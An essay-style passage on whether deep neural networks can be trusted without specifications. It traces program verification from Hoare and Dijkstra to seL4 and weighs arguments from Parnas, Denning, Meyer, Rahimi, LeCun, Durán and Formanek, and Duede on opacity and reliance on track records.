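# Deep learning and trust in computing

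## What computer science has expected of programs, and how a trained network differs

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them on examples. Engineers collect instances of a task, such as labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's outputs match the labels. The resulting program, a deep neural network, consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. These networks can recognise faces and translate between languages. Large language models are networks trained to continue text, and they can answer questions and write other programs. Deep neural networks fit badly with an older expectation in computer science that somebody writes down what a program must do, and engineers then give reasons, from testing and sometimes from mathematical proof, for believing that the program does it. The people who train a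 network usually have no such description, and they can rarely follow how the finished network arrives at an output. How much this matters depends on what the older expectation amounted to, which computer scientists have argued about since the 1960s.

### Specification, test and proof

A sorting program receives a list of numbers and has to return them in increasing order. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, has two clauses. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain exactly the numbers of the input, each as many times as before. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it a program that returned a row of zeros for every list would pass. Together, the clauses let anyone work out whether an output is right for a given input, with no room for opinion.

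A test of a sorting program runs it on one input, such as 3, 1, 2, and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3. A proof covers every possible list, so it has to use the steps inside the program. Quicksort, the method that made the British computer scientist Tony Hoare famous, is a good example, and Meyer (2026) explains it plainly in *Celebrating Tony Hoare’s mark on computer science*. The program picks one number from the list, the pivot, and swaps misplaced pairs until the smaller numbers are on the left and the larger ones are on the right. It then repeats the process on each part until no part has more than one number.

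This method always meets its specification. Swapping never adds or loses a number, so the second clause holds. For the first clause, suppose that the method sorts every list shorter than the current one. Both parts are shorter, so it sorts them, and since no number on the left exceeds any number on the right, the whole list is then in order. A list of one number is already in order, so the method also sorts lists of two numbers, then three, and so on for any length. Supposing that the method already works on shorter lists looks like cheating, and Hoare, whom Meyer quotes, thought that this explained the "aura of magic" around a programmer's first encounter with procedures that call themselves.

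Formal verification is a proof of this kind that a machine has found or checked. Its conclusion, a formal guarantee, holds for every input the proof covers, but only if the proof's assumptions are true. The argument about Quicksort, for example, assumes that the computer compares two numbers correctly.

### From certainty to cost

In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Twenty years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out general rules for deriving facts about a program from its text alone. His notation *P* {*Q*} *R* means that if *P* is true before program *Q* runs, then *R* is true when it finishes.

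Hoare's worked example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The program starts with the remainder *r* equal to *x* and the quotient *q* equal to 0. While *y* is no larger than *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. At the start, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. Each round takes one *y* out of *r* and adds one *y* to the product, so the equation stays true. When the loop stops, *r* is also smaller than *y*, so *q* and *r* meet the definition of quotient and remainder. The formal proof takes twelve lines. Hoare pointed out that his rules describe the result only if the program finishes. If *y* is zero, the equation stays true but the loop never ends.

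Hoare argued that once people had established with mathematical certainty that a program, its compiler (the program that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware were correct, they could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He contrasted this with how programmers usually worked: they tested a fair variety of cases, fixed what went wrong, and then believed that the program would always work.

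Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, explained what was wrong with that belief. His university in Eindhoven had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and although each took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the cases, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded, in a much-quoted remark, that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: if a program has few enough possible inputs, testing them all amounts to a proof.

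Dijkstra also concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so programmers have a duty to build programs whose internal structure supports an argument that they are correct. This duty matters more for larger programs, because if each of *N* components has a probability *p* of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. With a thousand components at 99.9 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent.

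The best-known attack on program verification is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own terms, generalised it and put it to use, not because a formal derivation exists. A program verification gets no such treatment, because nobody can bear to read it. The three authors imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the code agrees with its specification, but not how reliable it is or what happens beyond its limits.

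De Millo and colleagues also raised objections about specifications. What people want from a program starts as an informal wish, while the program is a formal object, and no proof can cover the step between them. Real specifications are also far more complicated than the one for sorting. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of operating systems filled volumes that nobody believed complete. De Millo and colleagues added that engineers make reliable bridges and aeroplanes without taking "reliable" to mean "perfect". They also noted that programmers already relied on some numerical methods that worked "for no reason that anyone knows", such as the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which rearranges large systems of equations so that a computer can solve them with less computation. For years users knew from experience that it beat its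 predecessor, before anyone could show why. This is an early case of reliance without explanation, though a mild one, because anybody could read the algorithm's steps and only its advantage over its predecessor was unexplained.

The same journal printed a reply, *Letter to the Editor*. Its author later credited the three with excellent observations but accused them of framing a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

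Hoare himself conceded in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that the problem of program correctness had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted". Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code. One analysis attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only about ten of them. Hardly any of this software had a proof. Hoare attributed its reliability to design reviews, severe testing, years of removing errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering, such as code that checks again for a condition that other code should already have excluded. The remaining errors were mostly on paths that users almost never took.

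Hoare's retraction was partial. He still held that research on proof had given programmers many of their best working concepts. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) said his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, when engineers need both. He now thought tests succeed because "they test the programmer, not the program", and people who write careless code do not last under a strict testing regime. This explanation works well for ordinary software, but it does not carry over easily to a trained network, whose rules no programmer wrote.

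Meanwhile other researchers had found a kind of proof that needs far less human labour than a full proof. In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced a logic for statements about how a program behaves over time, and in the early 1980s Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, built on it to develop model checking. A model checker is a program that examines the states a finite design can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, for instance that two parts of a machine never wait for each other for ever. It settles particular properties rather than the whole specification. Chip makers, who can hardly repair a chip once they have produced it, had adopted model checking by the mid-1990s.

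An Australian team also achieved full verification of a working system, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do with the machine. The team used Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof with a small logical core. This greatly weakens the complaint that nobody reads verifications. People have to scrutinise the specification and the core, which all Isabelle proofs share, but they can leave the thousands of lines in between to the machine. The proof still depends on its assumptions. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks could extract secrets from processors through inner workings that the chips' instruction-level description omits, and a proof that relies on that description does not cover these attacks.

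Verification provides a great deal of confidence, but it is expensive. The expense is justified for a microkernel, or for a cloud platform where strangers share hardware, but probably not for a restaurant's booking page. Hoare's "mathematical certainty" was an ideal that practice could approach but never quite reach. By 2009 Hoare also accepted that at some point an engineer will judge a specification to cost more than it returns, and that no proof protects against a mistake in the specification itself. Both sides of this argument assumed that a specification could be written, whatever the cost.

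### Training in place of a specification

Suppose a program in a car has to decide whether each camera image shows a pedestrian. Its input is a list of a million or more numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point. A specification would have to separate the lists that show a pedestrian from those that do not, and nobody knows how to write one. It would have to count a woman half hidden behind a van but not a life-size poster of her at a bus stop, and people might disagree about her reflection in a shop window. Albarghouthi observes that deep learning is used for such tasks because people cannot capture mathematically what the tasks entail.

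They can supply examples and a structure that is adjusted to fit them. Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds another number, and passes the result through a simple function, often one that replaces anything negative with zero. The smallest example in Albarghouthi has one input and computes max(0, 2*x* + 1), where 2 and 1 are the parameters. A practical network has a very large number of these units, arranged in layers that each feed the next. The last layer of the pedestrian network produces two scores, one for "pedestrian" and one for "no pedestrian", and the softmax formula converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12.

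Training sets the parameters, which start as random numbers and so give useless outputs at first. The training program feeds in a picture that people have labelled "pedestrian" and takes the network's output for that label, say 0.3. It calculates a penalty that is larger when this output is lower, commonly the output's negative logarithm, which is 1.20 for 0.3 and 0.11 for 0.9. It then uses backpropagation, a single pass backwards through the layers, to calculate for every parameter how much the penalty would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process over thousands or millions of pictures. Engineers then measure how often the network is right on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training.

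The exact specification in this process belongs to the training program, which must lower the average penalty over the examples. A network can meet that goal perfectly and still fail on the next photograph. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article in the journal that had published both Hoare and his critics, makes the gap between available and unseen data central to any attempt at verification. A network is meant to work on unseen data, so anyone who wants to prove something about it must first state assumptions about that data.

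Developers can still specify part of a network's behaviour. In Albarghouthi's example, altering a few pixels in an image should not make a network classify a person as a cupboard. A network that steers an aircraft away from collisions should turn right when another aircraft approaches from the left. Such conditions rule out some bad behaviour, but they still do not define "pedestrian".

### Statistical, nondeterministic, opaque

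A program can be statistical, nondeterministic or opaque. Critics of neural networks often treat these separate properties as one when they call the networks probabilistic, unpredictable black boxes. A program is statistical if its makers claim only that it gives the right output most of the time. It is nondeterministic if the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. It is opaque if even its makers cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

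| Program | Statistical | Nondeterministic | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort with a fixed rule for choosing the pivot | no | no | no |
| Rabin's test for prime numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Pedestrian network with its parameters fixed | yes | no | yes |
| Large language model that draws words at random | yes | yes | yes |

Michael Rabin's test, which De Millo and colleagues discuss, makes random choices to decide whether a very large number is prime. It has a tiny chance of error, but a mathematician can follow every step and prove how small that chance is. Once trained, the pedestrian network is a fixed mathematical function that gives the same scores for the same picture (apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware), but there is no comparable proof of how likely it is to err. *Trustworthy AI* calls learned models "inherently probabilistic" and describes the numbers on a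 network's connections as probabilities. Those numbers are not probabilities, since they can be negative or larger than 1. In a classifier like this one, only the final scores have the form of probabilities.

A large language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get two answers. Engineers can have the software always pick the most likely piece instead, which removes this source of variation but makes the model no less opaque. A model can remain opaque even when a company publishes every parameter, because there may be no one who can say what most of them contribute. *Trustworthy AI* compares such a model, crudely by its own admission, to a mass of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. Dijkstra's alternative to treating a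 program as a black box was to look inside and reason from its structure, but a trained network's structure supports no argument about pedestrians that a person could follow, even when anyone can inspect it.

Trust must similarly be distinguished from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. A driver may trust a car that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. Much of the 1979 dispute was about this difference. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked whether a proof could change anyone's confidence, while Hoare had asked what would justify it. Computer scientists usually break trustworthiness into several properties, including safety, security and privacy. The property most at issue with deep learning is reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses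 under stated conditions. Engineers sometimes set numerical targets for it.

People disagree about whether anyone can have good grounds for relying on a program if nobody wrote down what it should compute and nobody can fully follow how it computes it. One view is that they cannot, because justification requires a specification and an understanding of the mechanism. Another is that a long enough record of success justifies reliance, regardless of how the program works. A third is that the grounds come from the surrounding system, which engineers can specify and check even if one of its parts was trained. The disagreement is partly about what tests and proofs can establish, and partly about how reliable ordinary software ever was.

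## The case that a system nobody understands cannot be trusted

David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, argued in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." As a student half a century earlier, he had learned about artificial intelligence from some of the field's founders, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. He remembered them as clever people who wrote programs by trying something and fixing it when it failed. Parnas sided with his engineering teachers, who instead analysed problems and products thoroughly with physics and mathematics.

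### Programs with unknown limits

Parnas argued against heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb supported by experience but not theory. People can use such rules safely because most people ignore them when following them would be stupid, but a computer follows them regardless. Parnas therefore wanted programs whose makers can demonstrate correct behaviour in any situation that might arise, and can state the program's domain of applicability, the range of situations in which it works. A truly trustworthy program would also warn its users whenever they took it outside that range. He counted machine learning among the heuristic methods because learned programs may fail in unusual situations.

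He illustrated the problem with a story about a doctoral thesis. As a new professor, he asked two eminent colleagues, Allen Newell and Robert Floyd, how to recognise a good thesis topic. Each described a good thesis and a bad one, and Newell's good example was Floyd's bad one. That thesis presented an AI program that produced a parser, the part of a compiler that breaks a program into its components, from a grammar. Newell admired the thesis because it showed that AI could solve practical problems. Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that it handled fewer than known mathematical methods did.

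The complaint about unknown limits also applies to deep learning, since nobody can say exactly which photographs a pedestrian-recognition network classifies correctly. But Floyd had a better method to offer, and nobody has one for recognising pedestrians. Parnas's advice for such cases was to change the problem. A research laboratory once tried to build a robot to fetch tools from a heap on an assembly line, but its vision programs could not find the right tool. The laboratory then had workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded its location. The equivalent for cars would be to fence pedestrians off the road, which is feasible on a motorway but not in a town.

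Parnas allowed heuristics in two situations. A program may use one when its specification accepts several answers and the heuristic only chooses among them or orders them for presentation. It may also use one to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Choosing the pivot in Quicksort is a similar case, because a bad rule makes the program slower but never wrong. The pedestrian network has no such protection, because each picture has only one acceptable answer and neither of Parnas's conditions provides a way to correct a wrong one.

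He was especially worried about programs that "almost always work". Users keep checking a program that fails one time in ten, but they stop checking one that fails one time in 100,000. A failure may then go unnoticed, and by the time users notice one, they may be unable to manage without the program. Taken alone, this argument against trust would also apply to lifts and car brakes, which everybody depends on. But engineers know what makes brakes fail, such as worn pads or leaking fluid, and mechanics can inspect for it.

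A good record can also hide a simple weakness. Around 1964 a student, Robert Dupchak, built a box that played penny matching, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. The box beat Parnas and his fellow students so consistently that they thought it must be very intelligent. It only remembered its opponent's past moves and assumed that patterns would repeat, and anyone who knew this could beat it. A few years later Parnas examined a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them, and he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, who supervised the program's author, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

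Some of what Parnas wrote about neural networks is out of date. He said that they could perform simple tasks but that conventional programs were generally more efficient, and that conventional mathematical algorithms had outperformed them in several experiments. He also called character recognition unsolved, citing websites that blocked programs by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Neural networks now read such letters easily, and large language models do complex tasks such as writing working programs. A machine-learning program from Google also beat the best conventional chess program, as the Swiss magazine Horizons reported.

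Those results refute Parnas's assessment of what networks can do, but not his argument about unknown limits. According to the magazine Horizons, nobody knew quite how the chess program had won. The magazine also reported that Pascal Frossard's group in Lausanne had changed a picture of a sock so slightly that a person would barely notice, and a network then identified it as an Indian elephant. Frossard said researchers could often offer no guarantees for such systems.

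Parnas thought AI methods were least risky where a wrong answer, or no answer, is acceptable, as with a personal assistant on a phone, and he did not want to ban them everywhere. Eight years later, the Indian computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee made a similar distinction in *When Machines Imagine* (2025). He wrote that AI does not yet come with guarantees of correctness, so for now it is best suited to exploratory research and to discerning users. He considered the rush to put it into public-facing applications risky.

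### Looking for a safe operating range

Peter Denning, an American computer scientist, applied a standard close to Parnas's but judged some neural networks more favorably. His column *In Large Language Models We Trust?* (2025), published in Communications of the ACM, first divides trust between people into beliefs about competence, sincerity and care. A machine cannot care about anyone, so people have to rely on it as they would on a merchant they barely know, by checking that it does what its makers promised. Engineers do this by finding its safe operating range. Chip makers, for instance, raise a chip's clock speed until errors appear, then warn customers not to run it that fast.

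Nobody has found such a range for large language models. They sometimes hallucinate, producing errors or fabrications and often presenting them as fact, and no known restriction on the questions prevents this. Denning expected that testers could at best estimate each model's hallucination rate. He reported that early experiments had sometimes brought the rate down to about 15 per cent, too high for critical applications. That figure is weak evidence because any such rate depends on the questions and the model, and models change quickly. But even a lower rate would not give users what the chip's customers have, because they would know how often to expect a false answer but not which answers were false. In *Forecasting*, a column from later in 2025, Denning advised against using language models for any job that requires reliable prediction.

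Denning had a higher opinion of neural networks trained for a single task, and cited a theorem about continuous, bounded functions. A function is continuous if a small change in input produces only a small change in output, and bounded if its values stay within fixed limits. As Denning stated the theorem, a large enough network with enough training data will come within some error *E* of the correct output for every permitted input, including inputs absent from its training data. Larger networks and more data make *E* smaller. In weather forecasting, for example, networks predict the next few days acceptably but do worse beyond that, when chaotic processes such as turbulence dominate.

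Theorems of this kind support a weaker claim, that a suitable network exists. They do not show that training will find it, or give the value of *E* for a trained network. A finite set of examples also leaves gaps, where a continuous function can rise and fall steeply. Engineers could put a limit on the error there only if they already knew how steep the function can be.

Denning also draws his dividing line in a different place than his title suggests. He acknowledged that a map from images to names is not continuous, since changing a few pixels can change the name completely, and that no bound on the error exists for such a task. The pedestrian network therefore counts as fragile, like language models, even though its makers trained it for one purpose. He argued that language models are worse because they feed each word they produce back in as input, which can amplify an early mistake. His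 more favorable verdict applies to networks that estimate smoothly varying quantities, such as temperature or pressure, and probably not to most of the networks that people worry about.

### Five thousand modules

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, makes a related argument about programs that language models write. In *AI Does Not Help Programmers* (2023), he reported that he had found almost no use for ChatGPT in his own work. By 2025 he valued the creativity of such systems but objected that they compute the most likely answer, which may not be the right one. Suppose a company wants a list of customer numbers in increasing order with repeats removed. An ordinary sorting program resembles thousands of programs in the training data and gives the right result when the list has no repeats, but it is the wrong program because it leaves any repeats in the list.

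Meyer considers a program that is wrong but plausible the worst case, because it may go into service, whereas a programmer soon discards one that crashes at once. How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do, and Meyer sorts software into three classes on that basis. Class A contains systems whose failure could be disastrous, class B contains ordinary business software, and class C contains casual programs that users can easily do without. Using a language model's program unchecked may be acceptable in class C but would be reckless in class A.

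Meyer used Dijkstra's formula *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, the probability that a program of *N* modules is correct if each module is correct with probability *p*, to show how small error rates add up. If each module has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, a program of 1,000 modules has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a program of 5,000 modules has a chance of less than 1 per cent. The larger program would contain five faulty modules on average, so it would be surprising to find none. For a 90 per cent chance that a program of that size is faultless, each module would need to be correct with a probability of about 99.998 per cent.

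The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors in different modules are independent. Suppose that a single misunderstanding, with a probability of one in 1,000, spoils every module at once, and that nothing else goes wrong. Each module still has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, and so does the whole program, however many modules it has. A language model that writes all the modules could well repeat one misunderstanding in many of them, so the program may be more likely to work than the formula suggests. Dijkstra, in *EWD268*, called *p*<sup>*N*</sup> an upper limit on the chance that the whole program works, presumably because people can also join correct parts wrongly, but it is an upper limit only if errors do not cluster in this way.

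The formula also counts a program as incorrect if any module is faulty, which is too strict for most purposes. A program that fails about once in 10,000 runs because of one faulty module would still seem quite reliable to most users, as Hoare's telephone exchanges did. The blogger egdaylight points out a related assumption, that every component can interact with every other. Dijkstra expected good structure to prevent this and so avoid the exponential decline.

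Dijkstra was writing about programs made by people, and the calculation applies equally to them. A human programmer who gets 999 modules in 1,000 right also has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing 5,000 correct ones, so the calculation cannot show that AI-written programs are worse. Meyer's argument works only if review and testing catch people's mistakes better than they catch a language model's.

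There is some reason to believe this, though not much evidence. *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (Meyer, 2026) includes two sensible questions collected after a public talk, but neither is a measurement. A specialist in testing very large safety-critical systems wrote that many successful testing techniques depend on knowing what kinds of bugs people create, and that testers might have to rethink these techniques for code from AI. Another person asked how engineers could learn to recognise an AI's mistakes if they had never made such mistakes themselves.

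The amount of code may matter more than the kind of mistakes in it. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, claimed that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Ammann was arguing for a programme to close that gap, so the comparison is best read as an illustration. Still, if reviewers have a hundred times as much code to read and no more time, they will miss more mistakes, even if each module is as good as one written by a person.

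Even if a language model is opaque, people can read the programs it writes, test them and reason about their steps. Quicksort is equally correct whether a person or a model writes it. Meyer therefore objects to accepting such programs merely because they look right, and he proposes combining AI generation with formal proof. Kang and Shaw (2024) were more relaxed in *tl;dr*, concluding that AI may force software engineers to rethink what they mean by correctness and reliability but will not make their discipline irrelevant.

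### Alchemy and steam engines

Some of the sharpest criticism of deep learning came from within the field. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper that had proved its worth. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarised this as a complaint that researchers used more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quoted Rahimi as writing that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but he thought AI had become too important in society for such methods. In a news report that Bownds (2018) reposted, François Chollet, another Google researcher, said for example that practitioners had pet methods for setting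 the learning rate, which controls how much a program corrects itself after each mistake, without understanding why one was better than another.

Yann LeCun, a leading deep-learning researcher then at Facebook and New York University, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that the artefact has almost always come before the theory in the history of technology. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge. He compared insisting on methods with a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

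Rahimi and Recht asked for less than LeCun supposed. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics, and that they did not want anyone to invent less. They did think that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. They also corrected one of their own examples, in which a change in a rounding procedure had disrupted a training run. The two experts had presented this as evidence that the training method was unstable, but a colleague traced it to an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded a setting from 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Their other examples stood, including cases where adding up the same numbers in a different order produced a very different training result.

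In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said that the real problem was teaching. Experienced researchers did not explain models in terms of small building blocks, so newcomers saw whole models that worked like magic. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun claimed that neural networks could not be trusted, so it would be a mistake to cite Rahimi in support of Parnas.

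LeCun's history is a better reply to Rahimi than to Parnas, whose demand to know how a device works is mainly about its parts. James Watt, whom LeCun mentions, had no theory of thermodynamics, but he knew what every valve and piston in his engine did, and a mechanic could take it apart to find out why it had stopped. The makers of a neural network also lack, at least in part, a general theory of why such systems work as well as they do, and they cannot say what most of the parts of their own network contribute.

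### Relying on what other people understand

One objection to Parnas is that people constantly rely on things they do not understand. Passengers board aircraft without knowing any aerodynamics, and few drivers could explain how their brakes work. If "we" in Parnas's sentence means each user, his claim implies that almost nobody could trust anything more complicated than a simple tool.

His defenders can reply that somebody understands the brakes. The engineers who designed them can calculate how much force each pad applies and how hot the fluid may get, other engineers can check their work, and drivers benefit from this knowledge without having it. No single person understands every detail of an airliner, but its designers divided it into parts, and for each part some people know what it does and what it must do for the neighbouring parts. The company that trained the pedestrian network also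 employs people who understand the camera, the chips and the training program, but none of them can explain why the network's parameters together pick out pedestrians, and hiring more experts would not, at present, produce an explanation.

This reply works for brakes and aircraft but not for everything people rely on. Parnas himself recalled that early AI researchers asked human readers how they told an "8" from a "B", then wrote the readers' rules into programs. The rules consistently failed. Neither the readers nor the researchers could explain how the readers did it, yet nobody thought this was a reason to stop trusting people to read.

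## The case that a good record is enough

People trust a clerk to tell an "8" from a "B" because clerks nearly always get it right. An employer with doubts could test the clerk on a page of smudged serial numbers and count the mistakes, without knowing how eyesight works. On this view, people also have good grounds for relying on a trained network if it has succeeded often enough in conditions like those in which they will use it, even if nobody can follow how it works.

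### Reliable processes

Philosophers worked out a careful version of this view for computer simulations, using terms from Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. A weather simulation is essentially opaque to everyone because it performs more calculations than anyone could check in a lifetime.

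Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A computer may generate and discard its steps too quickly for a person to see them, or the person may have all the steps but no time to check them. A program that only prints "hello world" need not be opaque, since someone who knows the processor's circuits can justify every step. Most scientific computations are far too long for that. If scientists had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, they would not be justified in believing most of their simulations.

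Durán and Formanek reject the requirement. They build on process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People rely on their memories in this way without knowing how the brain stores anything. The difficulty is then to establish that a process is reliable without following its steps, and Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence:

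- verification and validation, which check that a program solves its equations properly and that its results agree with the world;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result survives changes in the model;
- the history of earlier successes and failures;
- the knowledge of experts.

They call this position computational reliabilism. A good record is only one part of it.

They wrote about simulations but thought that much of their account could extend to other uses of computers, if suitable methods for establishing reliability exist. Some of it applies to the pedestrian network. Its makers can compare its outputs with labelled photographs, alter the photographs to see whether the outputs change, and count its failures on the road. But they have no equations to verify it against, and no expert on traffic or eyesight can say whether a given parameter has a sensible value, whereas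 a physicist can explain any single line of a simulation. Trust in the network therefore has to depend more on its record than trust in a simulation does, because theory also supports the simulation.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine is probably the best precedent for relying on a record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium to stabilise mood for decades while its mechanism remained uncertain. But plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers hoped would protect them. They had more cancers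 and more deaths than the comparison group, so the organisers stopped the trial early.

Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know much less about the body, so a careful drug trial often deserves more confidence than the theory behind the drug. Likewise, if an opaque network detects a disease more accurately than any method doctors understand, a hospital that uses only methods its doctors understand will miss cases the network would have caught.

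Doctors, too, cannot fully explain how they adjust treatments for a patient's age and other illnesses, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. A program's accuracy is easier to measure than a doctor's, since researchers can run the program on thousands of cases and then run a revised version on the same ones.

Several researchers interviewed in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* took this view. Eric Topol, who directs a research institute in California, thought doctors should use a model validated in prospective trials, which follow new patients, even if they had no idea why it worked. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, was less worried that the new models were opaque than that nobody really knew how well they performed. He wanted to see their rates of false alarms and missed cases over time. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist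 at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that existing evidence could show how well the models performed, because historical medical data usually come from a mix of sources and do not represent any real process.

Lipton's doubt points to a weakness in the comparison with drugs. In a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, then measure what happens to them. The usual test of a network only checks its predictions against the recorded outcomes of old cases. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, more accurately than the alternatives. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, but only because doctors typically sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care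 that kept these patients' risk low. The network had been tested on predicting deaths under the existing treatment, not on choosing treatments. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

### Instruments and experts

Scientists often treat a neural network as they would an instrument or a human expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he argues that neither comparison justifies that reliance. He also denies that a good record is enough to justify it.

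His case against records starts with the fact that training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. The makers cannot tell from the test score which kind they have. In many fields, strange events are also more common than they would be under a bell curve. A driver rarely meets a pedestrian in a carnival costume, or one carrying a mattress, but there are so many such possibilities that some will keep turning up, and a test set can contain only a few.

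This is a good argument against relying on a single test set drawn from the same source as the training data, but a weaker one against relying on a record from actual use. If two networks behave differently on the road, enough driving will reveal the difference, at least in situations common enough to appear in the record. How much driving that takes is a separate problem about testing.

Duede then divides instruments into two kinds. A simulation implements a theory, so scientists who rely on it need to know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. Nobody knows this for a trained network, so his objection succeeds for instruments of this kind. A thermometer or a Geiger counter uses a physical process, and people can rely on such a process before they understand it. Duede's own examples are seventeenth-century astronomers, who lacked an adequate theory of their lenses, and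 alchemists, who tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. He argues that once experiments have established the conditions in which an instrument works, people can rely on it in those conditions because the physical process stays the same, just as mercury always expands in the same way.

These examples look similar to the case for trusting a network on its record. Duede replies that a network is a mathematical function with no direct causal connection to the world, and he sets calibration aside for the same reason. This reply is not convincing, because a fixed function is at least as regular as mercury, and when engineers connect the pedestrian network to a camera, a chain of causes runs from the pedestrian through the light and the chips to the output.

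A better reason is that we can infer more about untested conditions from tests of a thermometer than from tests of a network. If a thermometer is accurate at 10 and 20 degrees, it will be roughly accurate at 15, because mercury expands smoothly. A network that classifies two photographs correctly may fail on a third that looks much like both, and nobody can list all the conditions that testers would have to cover. Galileo could improve his telescopes by trial and learn what they were good for, but the makers of a network can do this only in part. Duede's conclusion therefore mostly holds, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

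He argues that trust in experts depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but the mathematician's reputation matters only because it suggests that a proof exists and that somebody competent has checked it. Deference has to end with a person who has the evidence. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them, so deference to the network would never reach such a person.

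This describes mathematicians well, but not the clerk, and only partly a radiologist who spots a tumour. Such people can give some account of what they saw, but their employers rely largely on how often they have been right. The comparison with experts is therefore stronger for skills of perception than Duede allows.

The comparison between a person and a network still fails because they make different kinds of mistakes. A tired clerk may read an "8" as a "B" but will not read it as an elephant, and an employer who has tested the clerk on clean and smudged print can guess how well the clerk will read faded print. People have lifelong experience of how other people's eyesight fails. They have no similar experience with a network that mistakes a slightly altered image of a sock for an elephant, so they can learn less from its test score than from the same score earned by a person.

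Duede does not conclude that scientists should stop using deep learning. He hopes that experiments on networks, in which researchers change the input and observe the effect, will eventually provide a new kind of justification, though he admits that these techniques are not yet robust.

### What engineers ask of a record

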